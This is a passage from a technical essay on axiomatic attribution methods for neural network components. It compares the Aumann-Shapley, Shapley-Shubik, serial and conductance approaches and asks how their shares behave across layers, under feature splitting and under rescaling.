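Sundararajan and Najmi tried to close this gap by arguing that, under linearity and affine scale invariance, every attribution problem is the difference of two cost-sharing problems. One shifts and flips the variables so that the baseline is zero and the actual values are positive, adds a steep linear function, as before, and then subtracts that function's shares. They concluded that any set of axioms that singles out the Aumann-Shapley or Shapley-Shubik method in economics also singles it out for models.

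Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in this argument as in the 2017 argument for path methods. Linearity and affine scale invariance don't exclude negative shares for the cost-like metrics, so the economists' theorem may not apply to either term of the difference. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom again fixes the gap.

For the Aumann-Shapley method, the extra axiom is necessary only to extend the result from polynomials to other metrics, though these include the metrics of nearly every real network. The earlier derivation of the shares of a²b from cubes of weighted sums did not depend on the sign of any share, and the same steps work for any polynomial.

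Even a valid uniqueness theorem may not settle which method to use. Sun and Sundararajan point out that someone attributing a change usually knows the function in advance. Several methods may satisfy all the axioms on that function, even if only one satisfies them on every function.

### Do the axioms mean anything for an activation?

Scale invariance has the clearest meaning, since the units of a neuron's activation are often arbitrary. The argument for requiring it is weaker for attention heads in the same layer, because they add their outputs to the same running total and so share a unit.

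Koster discusses a stronger axiom of Sprumont's called ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under any increasing change of scale, including nonlinear ones. The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies it and the Aumann-Shapley method does not. If we record a² instead of a in the running example, the metric becomes a plain product and the Aumann-Shapley shares change from 4/3 and 2/3 to 1 and 1. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the activation's numerical values are meaningful or only their order. Later layers mostly take weighted sums of activations, which suggests that the numerical values are meaningful.

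The upper bound is the hardest to justify, because a head with a small output doesn't need protection from the others. The bound also depends on how many components the researcher lists, since adding a head that contributes nothing raises every other head's bound from h(2xᵢ) to h(3xᵢ). It can look sensible by luck, as in the earlier example, where two heads contribute 3 and 1 and the metric jumps when their total passes 2. There the bound correctly gives the smaller head no credit. But if the jump comes at 1.5, the larger head can still cause it alone, yet the bound no longer stops the serial method from giving the smaller head half the credit.

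Average cost pricing fits heads that write to a common total, subject to the earlier reservations about whole heads and opposing signs. Sun and Sundararajan also report that Friedman and Moulin themselves found the axiom not very natural, because it constrains only part of the domain. The same objection applies to the upper bound, but not to scale invariance, which constrains the shares of every metric.

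If units are arbitrary, the serial method is ruled out. The remaining choice is between the Aumann-Shapley method, which satisfies average cost pricing, and the Shapley-Shubik method, which satisfies demand monotonicity.

Economists want demand monotonicity partly because customers could otherwise lower their bills by ordering more. That reason doesn't apply to neurons, but people who read explanations also have expectations about how shares should behave. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, treats monotonicity as one of the most important kinds of domain knowledge in finance. It considers several related axioms for Shapley values, including pairwise monotonicity, which requires that if switching on one input always does at least as much as switching on another, its share must be at least as large. The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies this axiom, but the Aumann-Shapley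 method violates it on a²b. Neither component does anything alone, so the axiom requires equal shares, but a gets twice as much as b.

How one switches a component off also matters here. A popular version of the Shapley value replaces a missing input with its average over the data points that match the remaining inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the model 100x + y, with three equally likely data points at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 lowers y's share from about 16 to about −8, even though the model is linear and raising y always raises its output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y gets credit for what it reveals about x. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but replacing a neuron's activation with an average conditional on other neurons would cause it, since activations are often strongly correlated.

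Inside a network, demand monotonicity matters most when researchers compare prompts or amplify a component. Suppose the metric is ab/(a + b) and a researcher amplifies head a from 1 to 3 while b stays at 1. The metric rises by 1/4, but a's Aumann-Shapley share falls from 1/4 to 3/16 and b's rises from 1/4 to 9/16. So if a component has a lower share on one prompt than on another, that is not evidence that it was less active there or did less to raise the metric.

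## Do shares agree from one layer to the next?

A researcher can divide the same metric among different lists of components, such as all the heads in a layer or only some of them, or the neurons of one layer or those of the layer below. The shares on one list may conflict with those on another. Economists have studied what happens when the list gets shorter, and machine-learning researchers have studied what happens when its components come from a different layer.

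### When one agent pays and leaves

Suppose several agents share a cost, and one of them pays and leaves. A method is consistent if applying it again to the remaining problem gives everyone else the same share as before. Koster (2011), in *Consistent cost sharing*, quotes Young's rationale that "no subgroup should want to 're-contract'". (Mirman and Tauman's axiom of the same name is a different one, about goods that affect cost only through their sum.)

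When one component pays its share and leaves, it isn't obvious what cost-sharing problem remains for the others. One approach follows Hart and Mas-Colell's work on cooperative games and keeps the leaver's quantity in place. Whatever quantities the others order, the remaining cost is the full cost minus what the leaver would pay given those quantities. For example, add a third component c to the running example, making the metric a²bc with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The exponents are 2, 1 and 1, so the Aumann-Shapley shares are 1, ½ and ½. If c pays its quarter of the total and leaves, the remaining cost is ¾a²b, or 1.5. The method gives two thirds of that to a and one third to b, so their shares are still 1 and ½.

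*Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* (2004) develops this idea for Aumann-Shapley prices, along with the notion of a potential, which is a single function whose slopes are the prices. With a baseline of zero, the function

P(x) = ∫₀¹ F(tx)/t dt

has this property, and it gives a short proof of consistency. Completeness means that aPₐ + bP_b + cP_c = F, where the subscripts denote slopes. After c pays, aPₐ + bP_b remains. The same function P, with c held fixed, is therefore a potential for the remaining problem. A cost function has only one potential, apart from an added constant, so the prices of a and b stay the same.

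Friedman showed that the Shapley-Shubik and serial methods are consistent too. The routes must meet some condition, because a path method could otherwise use the straight line for three agents and the serial route for two. In the example above, a and b would then get ½ and 1 after c left. Friedman's condition, associativity, rules out such mismatches between the routes for different problems, and any method generated by an associative path is consistent. His earlier working paper, *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing*, also identified a weaker condition on paths, separability, which guarantees only a very weak form of consistency.

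Friedman also introduced dummy consistency, which requires consistency only when the agent who leaves is a dummy. A dummy pays nothing and doesn't affect the cost, so the remaining cost is not in dispute. A method that switched from the straight line to the serial route when someone added a dummy would violate this axiom, since the shares of a²b would change from 4/3 and 2/3 to 2/3 and 4/3. In a network, dummy consistency means that listing the dead neurons doesn't change the other neurons' shares. The axiom is mild, but Friedman proved that any additive method that satisfies both it and demand monotonicity is fully consistent, which includes the serial and Shapley-Shubik methods. The Aumann-Shapley method violates demand monotonicity, so its consistency needs a separate argument, such as the one from the potential.

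The conclusion about the Shapley-Shubik method changes under Koster's definition of the remaining problem. He considers a single good whose cost depends on the total quantity. In his example, y units cost y², and three agents want 1, 2 and 3 units. Average cost pricing charges them 6, 12 and 18. Suppose the second agent pays 12 and leaves with 2 of the 6 units. She could have taken the third and fourth units or the first and last, since each pair added 12 to the cost, or she could have taken a third of every unit. Each possibility leaves a different cost function for the other two agents.

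Koster calls a method consistent if at least one such cost function leaves the other shares unchanged, and strongly consistent if all of them do. The serial method is consistent. Average cost pricing, which is the Aumann-Shapley method in this setting, is the only strongly consistent additive method. The Shapley-Shubik method isn't consistent.

The reason is easiest to see in the corresponding rationing problem, since Koster proved that an additive method is consistent exactly when its rationing rule is. Suppose three people claim 1, 2 and 3 units and there are 2 units to divide. Serving them in random order gives them 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 on average. If the third person leaves with 5/6, random order divides the remaining 7/6 into 1/2 and 2/3, so the first person gains 1/6 and the second loses 1/6.

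When researchers hold one part of a network fixed and divide the metric among the rest, they do something similar to letting one participant in a cost-sharing problem pay its share and leave. Suppose the metric is ac + b, with all three activations equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The Aumann-Shapley shares are ½ for a, 1 for b and ½ for c. If a researcher fixes c at 1 and divides the metric between a and b, each gets 1. c's share has gone to a, which now appears as important as b. To keep the original shares, the researcher must subtract the share c would receive at each level of a and b before dividing the rest.

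### The same metric at two layers

Hidden activations depend on the activations below them, which raises a problem that cost sharing doesn't have. For example, a network could have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a hidden layer of two neurons, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂³. Its output is y₁ times the cube root of y₂, which equals x₁x₂. Both inputs go from a baseline of 0 to 1, so both neurons do too.

At the input, the Aumann-Shapley shares are ½ for x₁ and ½ for x₂. If we instead treat the hidden layer as the input, the exponents are 1 and 1/3, and the shares are ¾ for y₁ and ¼ for y₂. The shares change even though y₁ is a copy of x₁ and x₂ affects the output only through y₂.

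The two calculations follow different paths. When the inputs are halfway to their values, y₂ is only 1/8, whereas on the straight line in the hidden layer, y₂ is ½ when y₁ is ½. So y₂ lags behind y₁ as the inputs move. In a product, the component that moves later gets more of the credit, so y₂ gets a larger share on the path the inputs produce than on the straight line.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed an axiom called partition consistency to exclude such disagreements. Suppose we can divide the inputs and hidden neurons into matching groups, so that each neuron depends only on inputs in the matching group. The axiom requires each group of neurons to have the same total share as its matching group of inputs.

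They also proposed a method that satisfies the axiom, called conductance. It splits each input's share according to the neurons through which the input acts. The conductance of neuron y for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dt

where the inputs move along the straight line from x′ to x. The second slope measures how much the input moves the neuron, and the first measures how much the neuron moves the metric. The neuron's total conductance is the sum over all inputs, and we can use it as the neuron's share.

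Suppose, for example, that y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₂ and the metric is y₁y₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero:

| | Through y₁ | Through y₂ | Share of input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Total conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row sums to its input's Aumann-Shapley share by the chain rule, and each column sums to its neuron's total conductance. The row totals and the column totals each add up to the change in the metric. These equalities hold for any network with suitable slopes, even one that doesn't divide into groups.

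The individual entries are useful because they connect a neuron to particular inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues used them on a sentence classifier to look for filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions) that handle negation. They found three filters through which the phrase "not good" had a large effect, then searched about 4,000 other sentences for cases where those filters had high conductance. Most of the matches involved negation or words that weaken a claim, with some errors. A different set of filters, more clearly specific to negation, handled "not bad". The straight line in the hidden layer gives each filter a share but doesn't divide that share among the words.

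### What the axioms imply for hidden layers

Dhamdhere and colleagues proved two theorems about the shares of hidden neurons. In both, h computes the hidden layer from the inputs, and g computes the metric from the hidden layer.

Their first theorem assumes linearity, completeness and insensitivity, which is the dummy axiom applied to hidden neurons. If activations take only finitely many evenly spaced values, every method that satisfies these axioms is a weighted average of path methods in the hidden layer. The paths may depend on the input, the baseline and h, but not on g.

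The proof adapts Wang and Friedman's flow argument but drops their assumption that shares are nonnegative. Some numbers on the grid's edges can therefore be negative, and the proof treats these as flow in the opposite direction. A standard result from integer programming then splits the flow into routes, which can double back or leave the range between baseline and actual values. This answers, for finite grids, the question that Lundstrom and colleagues left open for continuous activations.

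Conductance needs routes that double back, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall as the inputs move in a straight line.

Their second theorem concerns methods that choose the hidden-layer path without regard to h. It states that no such method based on a single path is partition consistent with integrated gradients at the input. Two networks are enough to show why:

1. Let the hidden layer copy the inputs. Partition consistency then requires the hidden shares to equal the Aumann-Shapley shares, for every g and every pair of endpoints.
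2. Now let y₂ = x₂³, and let g be y₁ times the cube root of y₂. Since the method ignores h, step 1 already fixes the shares at ¾ and ¼. But partition consistency with the inputs requires ½ and ½.

Neither step uses the fact that the method follows a single path. The same argument therefore rules out averages over paths, and any other method whose shares depend only on g and the hidden layer's endpoints. Nor does the conflict depend on the cube root's infinite slope at zero. It also arises in the running example, a²b, if the hidden layer computes a² and copies b, because the Aumann-Shapley shares change when a² replaces a. (Dhamdhere and colleagues use y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂ with the metric √y₁ · y₂, and report a hidden share of 2/3 for y₁ at an input of (1, 1). It should be 1/3, but neither value matches the required ½.)

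Using the Shapley-Shubik method at both layers instead gives ½ and ½ at each layer of the cube-root network, because switching on x₂ is the same as switching on y₂. But this agreement fails when several inputs feed one neuron. Suppose y₁ = x₁x₂, y₂ = x₃ and the metric is y₁y₂, with every input at 1. Each input gets 1/3, so the two inputs to y₁ get 2/3 together, while y₁ itself gets only ½. The conductance of y₁ is 2/3, which matches its inputs' total.

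Conductance satisfies linearity, insensitivity, completeness and partition consistency, but Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the only method that does. Partition consistency has an effect only when the network divides into separate groups. A rule that used conductance for those networks and the straight line for all others would satisfy the same four axioms. In a transformer, the activations at the last word usually depend on every word of the prompt after the first attention layer, so there is only one group and partition consistency requires nothing beyond completeness. The theorem therefore gives little support for using conductance in a transformer. A better reason to use it is the bookkeeping in the table above, which works for any network.

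Methods that pass credit backward through the network one layer at a time can also produce shares that agree from one layer to the next. DeepLIFT, for example, starts from the difference between the actual and baseline outputs and distributes it backward using the corresponding differences in activations. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that DeepLIFT and two similar methods satisfy all four axioms, but that their shares depend on how the network implements its function. Suppose two neurons copy x₁ and x₂, both inputs are 1, and the metric is the product of the two neurons. These methods give each neuron ½. If we replace the second neuron with two neurons that each compute √x₂, and multiply all three together, the function is the same, but each neuron now gets 1/3. The first neuron's conductance is ½ in both networks.

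### Neuron integrated gradients

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that total conductance can be computed without summing over inputs, although its formula seems to require a separate calculation for each one. Dhamdhere and colleagues (2018) limited one test in the first version of their paper to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly.

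As the inputs move along the straight line, input i moves at speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ and moves the neuron at (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂y/∂xᵢ. Adding these up over the inputs gives dy/dt, the neuron's own speed. Total conductance is therefore

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dt dt

This is the formula for a path method in the hidden layer, whose path is the activations the network computes as its inputs move. Shrikumar and colleagues call their implementation neuron integrated gradients. The name is easy to misread, because the method follows this usually curved path, while integrated gradients applied directly to the hidden layer follows a straight line. The two methods give the same result if the hidden layer is a linear function of the inputs, because a linear function maps a straight line to a straight line.

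In the cube-root network, the path is y₁ = t and y₂ = t³. The output's slope in y₁ is the cube root of y₂, which is t on this path, so y₁ gets the average of t from 0 to 1, which is ½. The remaining ½ goes to y₂, and the hidden shares match the input shares.

To approximate the integral, we run the network on a series of inputs between the baseline and the actual input. At each step, we multiply the metric's slope in each neuron by the change in that neuron's activation since the previous step, then add up the products. One backward pass per step gives the slopes for a whole layer, so the method takes about as much compute as ordinary integrated gradients.

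As before, errors in different shares can cancel. With four steps in the cube-root network, the shares are about 0.63 and 0.42 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. They sum to 1.04, close to the correct total of 1, but the first is 25 percent too high and the second 16 percent too low. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the individual shares change is safer than checking only their sum.

There is less evidence about whether agreement between layers makes shares more useful. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the filters of an image classifier by several scores and trained simple classifiers on the highest-ranked filters. With five filters, the average accuracy over four tasks was 69 percent for conductance and 57 percent for the next best score, the filter's activation times the slope at the actual input. This supports using a path instead of a single slope. But neither they nor Shrikumar and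 colleagues included the natural alternative, the straight line in the hidden layer.

### Baselines that match across layers

Shares can also differ between layers because of the baselines, whichever path one chooses. Researchers often use a component's mean activation over many texts as its baseline, but running one layer's mean activations through the network generally doesn't produce the next layer's mean activations.

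Suppose an activation x is −1 on half the texts and 1 on the other half, and a neuron in the next layer computes y = max(x, 0). Setting x to its mean of 0 gives y = 0, but the mean of y is ½. If the metric is y and x = 1 on the prompt under study, the metric rises by 1 from the baseline that uses the mean of x and by ½ from the baseline that uses the mean of y. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore assign shares that sum to 1 at the first layer and ½ at the second, so the shares cannot agree.

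Using zero at every layer causes the same problem. A logistic unit outputs ½ when its input is 0, and many units add a constant to their inputs, so a layer of zeros rarely produces zeros in the next layer.

Running the network on a contrasting prompt and using the activations at each layer as that layer's baseline avoids the mismatch, because the total to share out is then the same at every layer. Conductance does this automatically, since its hidden baseline is whatever the network computes from the input baseline. With such a baseline, a neuron with zero activation on the actual prompt can receive credit if it was active on the contrasting one.

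Researchers who want to compare a prompt with typical text can compute shares from many baseline prompts and average the shares instead of the activations. In the example, the metric rises by 1 from the baseline x = −1 and by 0 from the baseline x = 1, so the average is ½ at both layers. In general, the averaged shares at each layer sum to the metric on the actual prompt minus its mean over the baseline prompts. However, each baseline prompt needs its own calculation.

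### The price of agreement

Under conductance, a neuron's share depends on the layers below it. Suppose the metric is y₁y₂ and both neurons go from 0 to 1. If each neuron copies its input, each gets ½. If y₂ = x₂³ instead, y₁ gets ¼ and y₂ gets ¾, although both neurons still go from 0 to 1 and the layers above them are unchanged. The two neurons are interchangeable in the later calculation, so the unequal shares violate the symmetry axiom at the hidden layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept this and argue that symmetry should take the lower layers into account.

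Conductance also fails to satisfy average cost pricing. If two heads write to a common total and the metric is the square of that total, the same activations give conductances of 3/2 and 5/2, but average cost pricing requires 2 and 2. The theorems that single out the Aumann-Shapley method therefore support conductance only at the input. At the hidden layer, they support the straight-line method, which disagrees with the input shares.

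In exchange, a neuron's conductance doesn't change if we record its activation on a different scale, even a nonlinear one. Recording y₂ or its cube root gives the same conductance because the network passes through the same states. Sprumont's ordinality axiom requires this invariance, and using a straight line through the layer's activations violates it. The choice of scale still matters at the input, where conductance uses a straight line.

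The input baseline can also affect the shares when it has no effect on the hidden baseline. Suppose y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂ and the metric is y₁y₂, with both inputs at 1:

| Input baseline | Hidden baseline | Conductance of y₁ | Conductance of y₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, y₁ starts and ends at 1, but falls to 0 as x₁ passes through zero. Its share shrinks as it falls and grows by more as it rises again, because y₂ is larger by then. A neuron can thus receive two thirds of the total even though its activation is the same at the baseline and on the actual prompt, while its share along the straight line in the hidden layer is zero.

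This is a serious concern for language models because their inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. The point halfway between the embeddings of "France" and "Italy" usually doesn't represent a word. A hidden neuron's behavior at such points can affect its conductance, even if the neuron never behaves that way on real text. The straight line in the hidden layer, meanwhile, can pass through combinations of activations that the network wouldn't compute from any input.

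Conductance is the natural method if a researcher wants to know how the change from one prompt to another reached the answer, because the lower layers are part of that explanation. If the researcher instead plans to edit a layer's activations directly and wants to know how the rest of the network uses them, it doesn't matter how those activations arose, and the straight line in that layer makes more sense. Some circuit-finding scores move the inputs and others move the activations, so two scores described as integrated gradients may not be comparable.

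## Do shares change when components are split, merged or rescaled?

A network has no agreed list of parts. A researcher can treat an attention head as one component or as the dozens of numbers it outputs, and a layer's neurons as thousands of components or as one block. The learned features in a layer depend on the model that extracts them. Two researchers studying the same behavior may therefore start from different lists. They can compare their results only if the method gives a part the same credit under both lists.

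### Splitting one component

Suppose component a in the running example, a²b, consists of n equal parts that the rest of the network adds up. The metric is now (a₁ + … + aₙ)²b, where each part equals 1/n and b = 2. Splitting a this way lengthens the list of components without changing what the network computes.

The Shapley-Shubik method switches on the n + 1 components in random order. The metric is zero until b is on, and b is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of the parts up to n. If b comes after k of them, it raises the metric from 0 to 2(k/n)². Its share is the average of these increases:

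2/(n + 1) × (0² + 1² + … + n²)/n² = 2/3 + 1/(3n)

This uses the formula 1² + 2² + … + n² = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. The total is 2, so the parts of *a* together receive the remaining 4/3 − 1/(3n).

| Number of parts | Shapley-Shubik, total for a | Aumann-Shapley, total for a | Serial, total for a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 7/6 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 13/10 | 4/3 | 1/15 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

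Under the Aumann-Shapley method, each part moves 1/n as far as a did and has the same average slope, so the parts' shares always add up to 4/3. The serial method instead raises all the parts at the same speed as b, so a as a whole rises n times as fast as before and finishes earlier, which lowers its total share to 2/(3n).

The Shapley-Shubik total also depends on the sizes of the parts. Two equal parts together get about 1.17, while parts of 0.9 and 0.1 get 1.06.

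Splitting b has no effect on the Shapley-Shubik shares here, because b enters the metric with an exponent of 1. In general, though, the shares depend on which components a researcher divides finely. For the metric a²b² at the same activations, the total is 4, and the Shapley-Shubik method gives a and b 2 each. If we split a into very many parts and leave b whole, a gets 8/3 and b gets 4/3. If we split b finely too, both return to 2. A list that mixes single neurons with whole attention heads can therefore give more credit to the components that the researcher divided.

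### Sprumont's theorem

Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, turned this stability into an axiom. Each agent requests a whole number of units of its own good. The discrete Aumann-Shapley method treats every unit as a separate player and charges each agent the sum of its units' Shapley values. Sprumont proved that, among complete methods, this is the only one that satisfies additivity, dummy and No Merging or Splitting. The last axiom means that agents never gain by splitting their demand among several agents or merging several demands into one.

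One variant of the theorem replaces the third axiom with a condition called No Reshuffling. It requires that if a group of agents consume perfect substitutes, their combined bill depends only on their combined quantity. The ordinary Shapley-Shubik method violates this condition, as the parts of 0.9 and 0.1 above show.

Even if agents never gain directly from splitting, they may gain through side deals. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, give an example in which an agent pays 4 both before and after splitting in two, but the split lowers another agent's bill from 2 to 1. The first agent could then offer to split in return for part of the saving. To prevent such deals, they also define a strong version of the requirement, in which a split must also leave everyone else's share unchanged. The strong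 version is the natural one for networks, since listing a as two parts is no reason to change b's credit.

With the strong version, a short argument leads to the Aumann-Shapley method:

1. Renaming a component is a trivial split, into one part. Shares therefore can't depend on names, and interchangeable components with equal quantities get equal shares.
2. Split every component into single units, each of which is either off or on. For such components, completeness, additivity, dummy and equal treatment of interchangeable components leave only the Shapley value.
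3. Merge the units again. Each component's share must be the sum of its units' shares.

These steps don't depend on the sign of any share. If the local version of the dummy axiom holds, the argument also covers metrics that fall as activations rise.

Bahel and Trudeau found that infinitely many methods, not just one, are immune to splitting and merging in a broader model where an agent can lower the cost by contributing technology even if it orders nothing. A network layer fits Sprumont's simpler model, because the calculation above the layer depends only on its activations.

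A bigger obstacle is that activations have no smallest unit. If a unit of a is 1/n, a's share under the discrete method is 4/3 − 1/(3n), the same number as before. So the discrete method's shares don't change however a fixed set of units is regrouped, but they still depend on the size of the units. As the units of all components shrink, that dependence fades and the shares approach those of the straight line, as in the heap of corn.

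Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, use such a grid to explain what would change a model's decision. They divide each input's move into m steps and treat the steps as players. One step per input gives the ordinary Shapley value, and finer grids approach integrated gradients. Because the steps of one input are interchangeable, the computation only has to track how many steps each input has taken, not every combination of steps. On a dataset of credit applicants, dividing the moves changed the ranking of the inputs in 12.3 percent of cases. On heart disease data, it changed the sign of cholesterol's contribution. Belahcen and Mussard call the coarse result a sign error, but both results satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy, so calling the coarse one wrong requires first accepting the finer division.

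### Heads taken singly or in groups

The parts of *a* were substitutes, but heads in a group often do different jobs, and a researcher may still want to treat them as one component. Samet and Tauman's aggregation axiom covers this case. If a producer sells one unit of each of two goods as a bundle, the bundle's price must be the sum of the two prices.

For every smooth metric, the Aumann-Shapley method gives a merged group of heads the sum of its members' shares. Raising the group together along the straight line moves each head exactly as before, so in every small step the group's credit is the sum of its members' credits. For the same reason, a single head gets the same share whether we treat it as one component or add up the shares of the numbers it outputs.

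Aggregation can help replace additivity. Samet and Tauman combine it with separability, which requires that goods produced independently have independent prices. Suppose a metric is F + G. Make two copies of every component, and use one set to compute F and the other to compute G. By separability, each copy gets the price it would have in its own metric. Then bundle each component's two copies together. By aggregation, the component's price for F + G is the sum of its prices for F and for G. So anyone who wants shares to stay consistent when components are regrouped, and who accepts separability, must also accept additivity.

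The Shapley-Shubik method violates aggregation. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a language model recognizes the idiom "raining cats and dogs" only when the whole phrase is present. "Raining" gets a quarter of the credit when each word is one input, but two fifths in total when it is split into "rain" and "-ing".

Under the Shapley-Shubik method, merging components into a group changes the credit only through interactions that involve at least two members of the group and at least one outsider. Any metric of on-off components is a sum of amounts, each of which appears only when every component in a particular set is on, and the method divides each amount equally within its set. Suppose a set contains k members of the group and r outsiders. The k members together get k/(k + r) of the amount as separate components,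 but 1/(1 + r) as a single merged component. These fractions are equal only when k = 1 or r = 0. The difference can be large. If a behavior requires all 12 heads in a layer, 11 of them together get 11/12 of the credit as separate components and half of it as a group.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different measure for groups, which assigns "rain" and "-ing" two fifths in either case. But it counts only interactions that involve every member of the group, so if two components each add 1 to the metric and do not interact, the pair gets zero. The measure is therefore unsuitable for dividing a total, though it can help a researcher decide whether a set of inputs acts as a unit, which is its intended purpose.

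No other rule for on-off components can fix the problem. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, proved that a complete rule that ignores names cannot make both merging and splitting unprofitable. For example, suppose three components raise the metric by 1 only when all are on. Such a rule must give each of them 1/3. If two of them are merged, the rule must give each of the two remaining components 1/2, so the merged pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Merging can also raise the joint share. Knudsen and Østerdal give a game with four interchangeable players in which merging two of them raises their joint Shapley value from 4.5 to about 4.67.

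Merging components doesn't change their combined Aumann-Shapley share, because the method also uses the metric's values when components are partly active. Suppose the metric is abc, with all three activations equal to 1. If we merge a and b into one component and scale it to a fraction t of its full activation, the metric becomes t²c. The exponent shows that the component contains two factors, so the pair gets 2/3 whether or not we merge it. Tests that only switch components fully on or off can't distinguish the pair from a single factor. The drawback of the Aumann-Shapley method is that the shares depend on how the network responds to half-active heads.

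### Features that divide into finer ones

This problem arises in practice with learned features. A sparse autoencoder, one kind of model that extracts them, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each a direction chosen from a long list, plus an error. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same layer, a feature often splits into finer ones. For example, a feature for France might become separate features for French food, politics and place names.

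The Aumann-Shapley method uses the average slopes, ḡ, along the line from the layer's baseline to its actual state. If the error counts as a component, the line and these slopes are the same whatever the list of features. A feature that contributes v to the layer's total movement gets a share of ḡ · v, the sum of each entry of v times the corresponding average slope. If several finer features replace it and their contributions sum to v, their shares sum to its old share.

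In the running example, the average slopes are 4/3 for a and 1/3 for b. Suppose one feature contributes the whole movement in a, which is (1, 0), and a larger autoencoder splits it into two features that contribute (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3). Aumann-Shapley gives these about 0.90 and 0.43, which sum to 4/3, the same share the undivided feature gets. The Shapley-Shubik method gives the two features 1.16 in total, but gives the undivided feature 1.

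But splitting a feature can change the ranking even when the total share stays the same. Suppose a feature has a share of 1 on every prompt, and it splits into ten features that are each active on a different tenth of the prompts. Each of the ten has an average share of 0.1. A researcher who keeps only features with an average share above 0.2 would keep the original feature but discard all ten that replace it, although the network hasn't changed.

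Averaging by root mean square causes a different distortion. Each of the ten features has a root mean square share of 0.32, so their scores sum to about 3.2 instead of 1. The squares of the scores still sum to 1 in this example because no two of the features are ever active together, but in general they need not sum to 1.

A feature can also split unevenly. On prompts about French places, a feature for French place names may activate instead of the general feature for France, which still activates on the other prompts about France. With a baseline of zero, the general feature then gets no share on the prompts about places, and someone who looks only at that feature might conclude that the model answers them without using the concept of France. Adding up the shares of related features corrects this, but the researcher has to know which features are related, and that can't be determined from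 the axioms.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network still computes the same function. In a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, we can choose c independently for each one.

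Rescaling makes the neuron's activation c times as large and the metric's slope in that activation 1/c times as large. It can thus put any active neuron first in a ranking by activation alone, and a ranking by slope alone is just as easy to manipulate. In the Aumann-Shapley formula, the distance from the baseline to the activation is multiplied by c and the average slope is divided by c, so the share stays the same. This requires the baseline to be rescaled too, which happens automatically if it is zero, the mean activation or the activation on a contrasting prompt. A baseline fixed at some other number, such as 1, would break the invariance.

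The Shapley-Shubik method also passes this test, but the serial method again fails it. Scale invariance has to be a separate requirement because it doesn't follow from the axiom that shares depend only on the function computed. The two networks compute the same function of the inputs but different functions of the hidden activations, so that axiom doesn't apply to either comparison at the hidden layer.

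The scale that training selects seems a poor basis for assigning credit to neurons. Training often penalizes the squares of the weights, and this penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall. That might justify treating the trained activations as having natural units, but the scale comes from the penalty, and changing it after training leaves every output the same.

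We can split a neuron in a ReLU network without changing the network's output by copying the neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. The Aumann-Shapley method then gives each copy half of the original share, while the Shapley-Shubik method may change their combined share.

### Changing coordinates

Rescaling changes one component at a time, but some changes mix components and still leave the output unchanged. Inside an attention head, we can apply any invertible linear map to the numbers the head carries from one position to another and undo it in the weights that multiply them next. So individual numbers inside the head have little meaning of their own.

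Apollo Research's *Interpretability* (2024), a short post from an AI safety organization, uses this freedom to argue for the straight-line path. The organization wanted to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. The post adds a fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, to the four in the 2017 argument for path methods. If we rotate the axes so that the layer's activation, measured from the baseline, lies along the first axis, all the credit must go to the first coordinate, because the others are zero.

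The proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, which reduces the possible methods to averages over one-way routes. It then uses a metric that penalizes any departure from the straight line. In simplified form, let u be the distance covered in the direction of the activation and r the distance from the line, and let the metric be u · e^(−r²). The slope in u is e^(−r²), so the first coordinate gets the integral of e^(−r²) as u rises. The total is the full distance, so the other coordinates together get

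∫ (1 − e^(−r²)) du

On a one-way route u never decreases, so this is positive unless the route stays on the line. Any average that includes a route that leaves the line therefore gives credit to coordinates that end where they started, which violates the fifth axiom.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the routes stay fixed when the axes rotate, which the axiom as stated doesn't require. If we reapply the Shapley-Shubik method in the rotated coordinates, only the first coordinate differs from its baseline, so it gets all the credit, the perpendicular direction gets zero, and the method satisfies the axiom. If we instead keep the two original routes, a first or b first, and measure their credit along the rotated axes, the perpendicular direction gets 1/15 in the running example. The argument works only with a stronger axiom that requires the same routes in every coordinate system.

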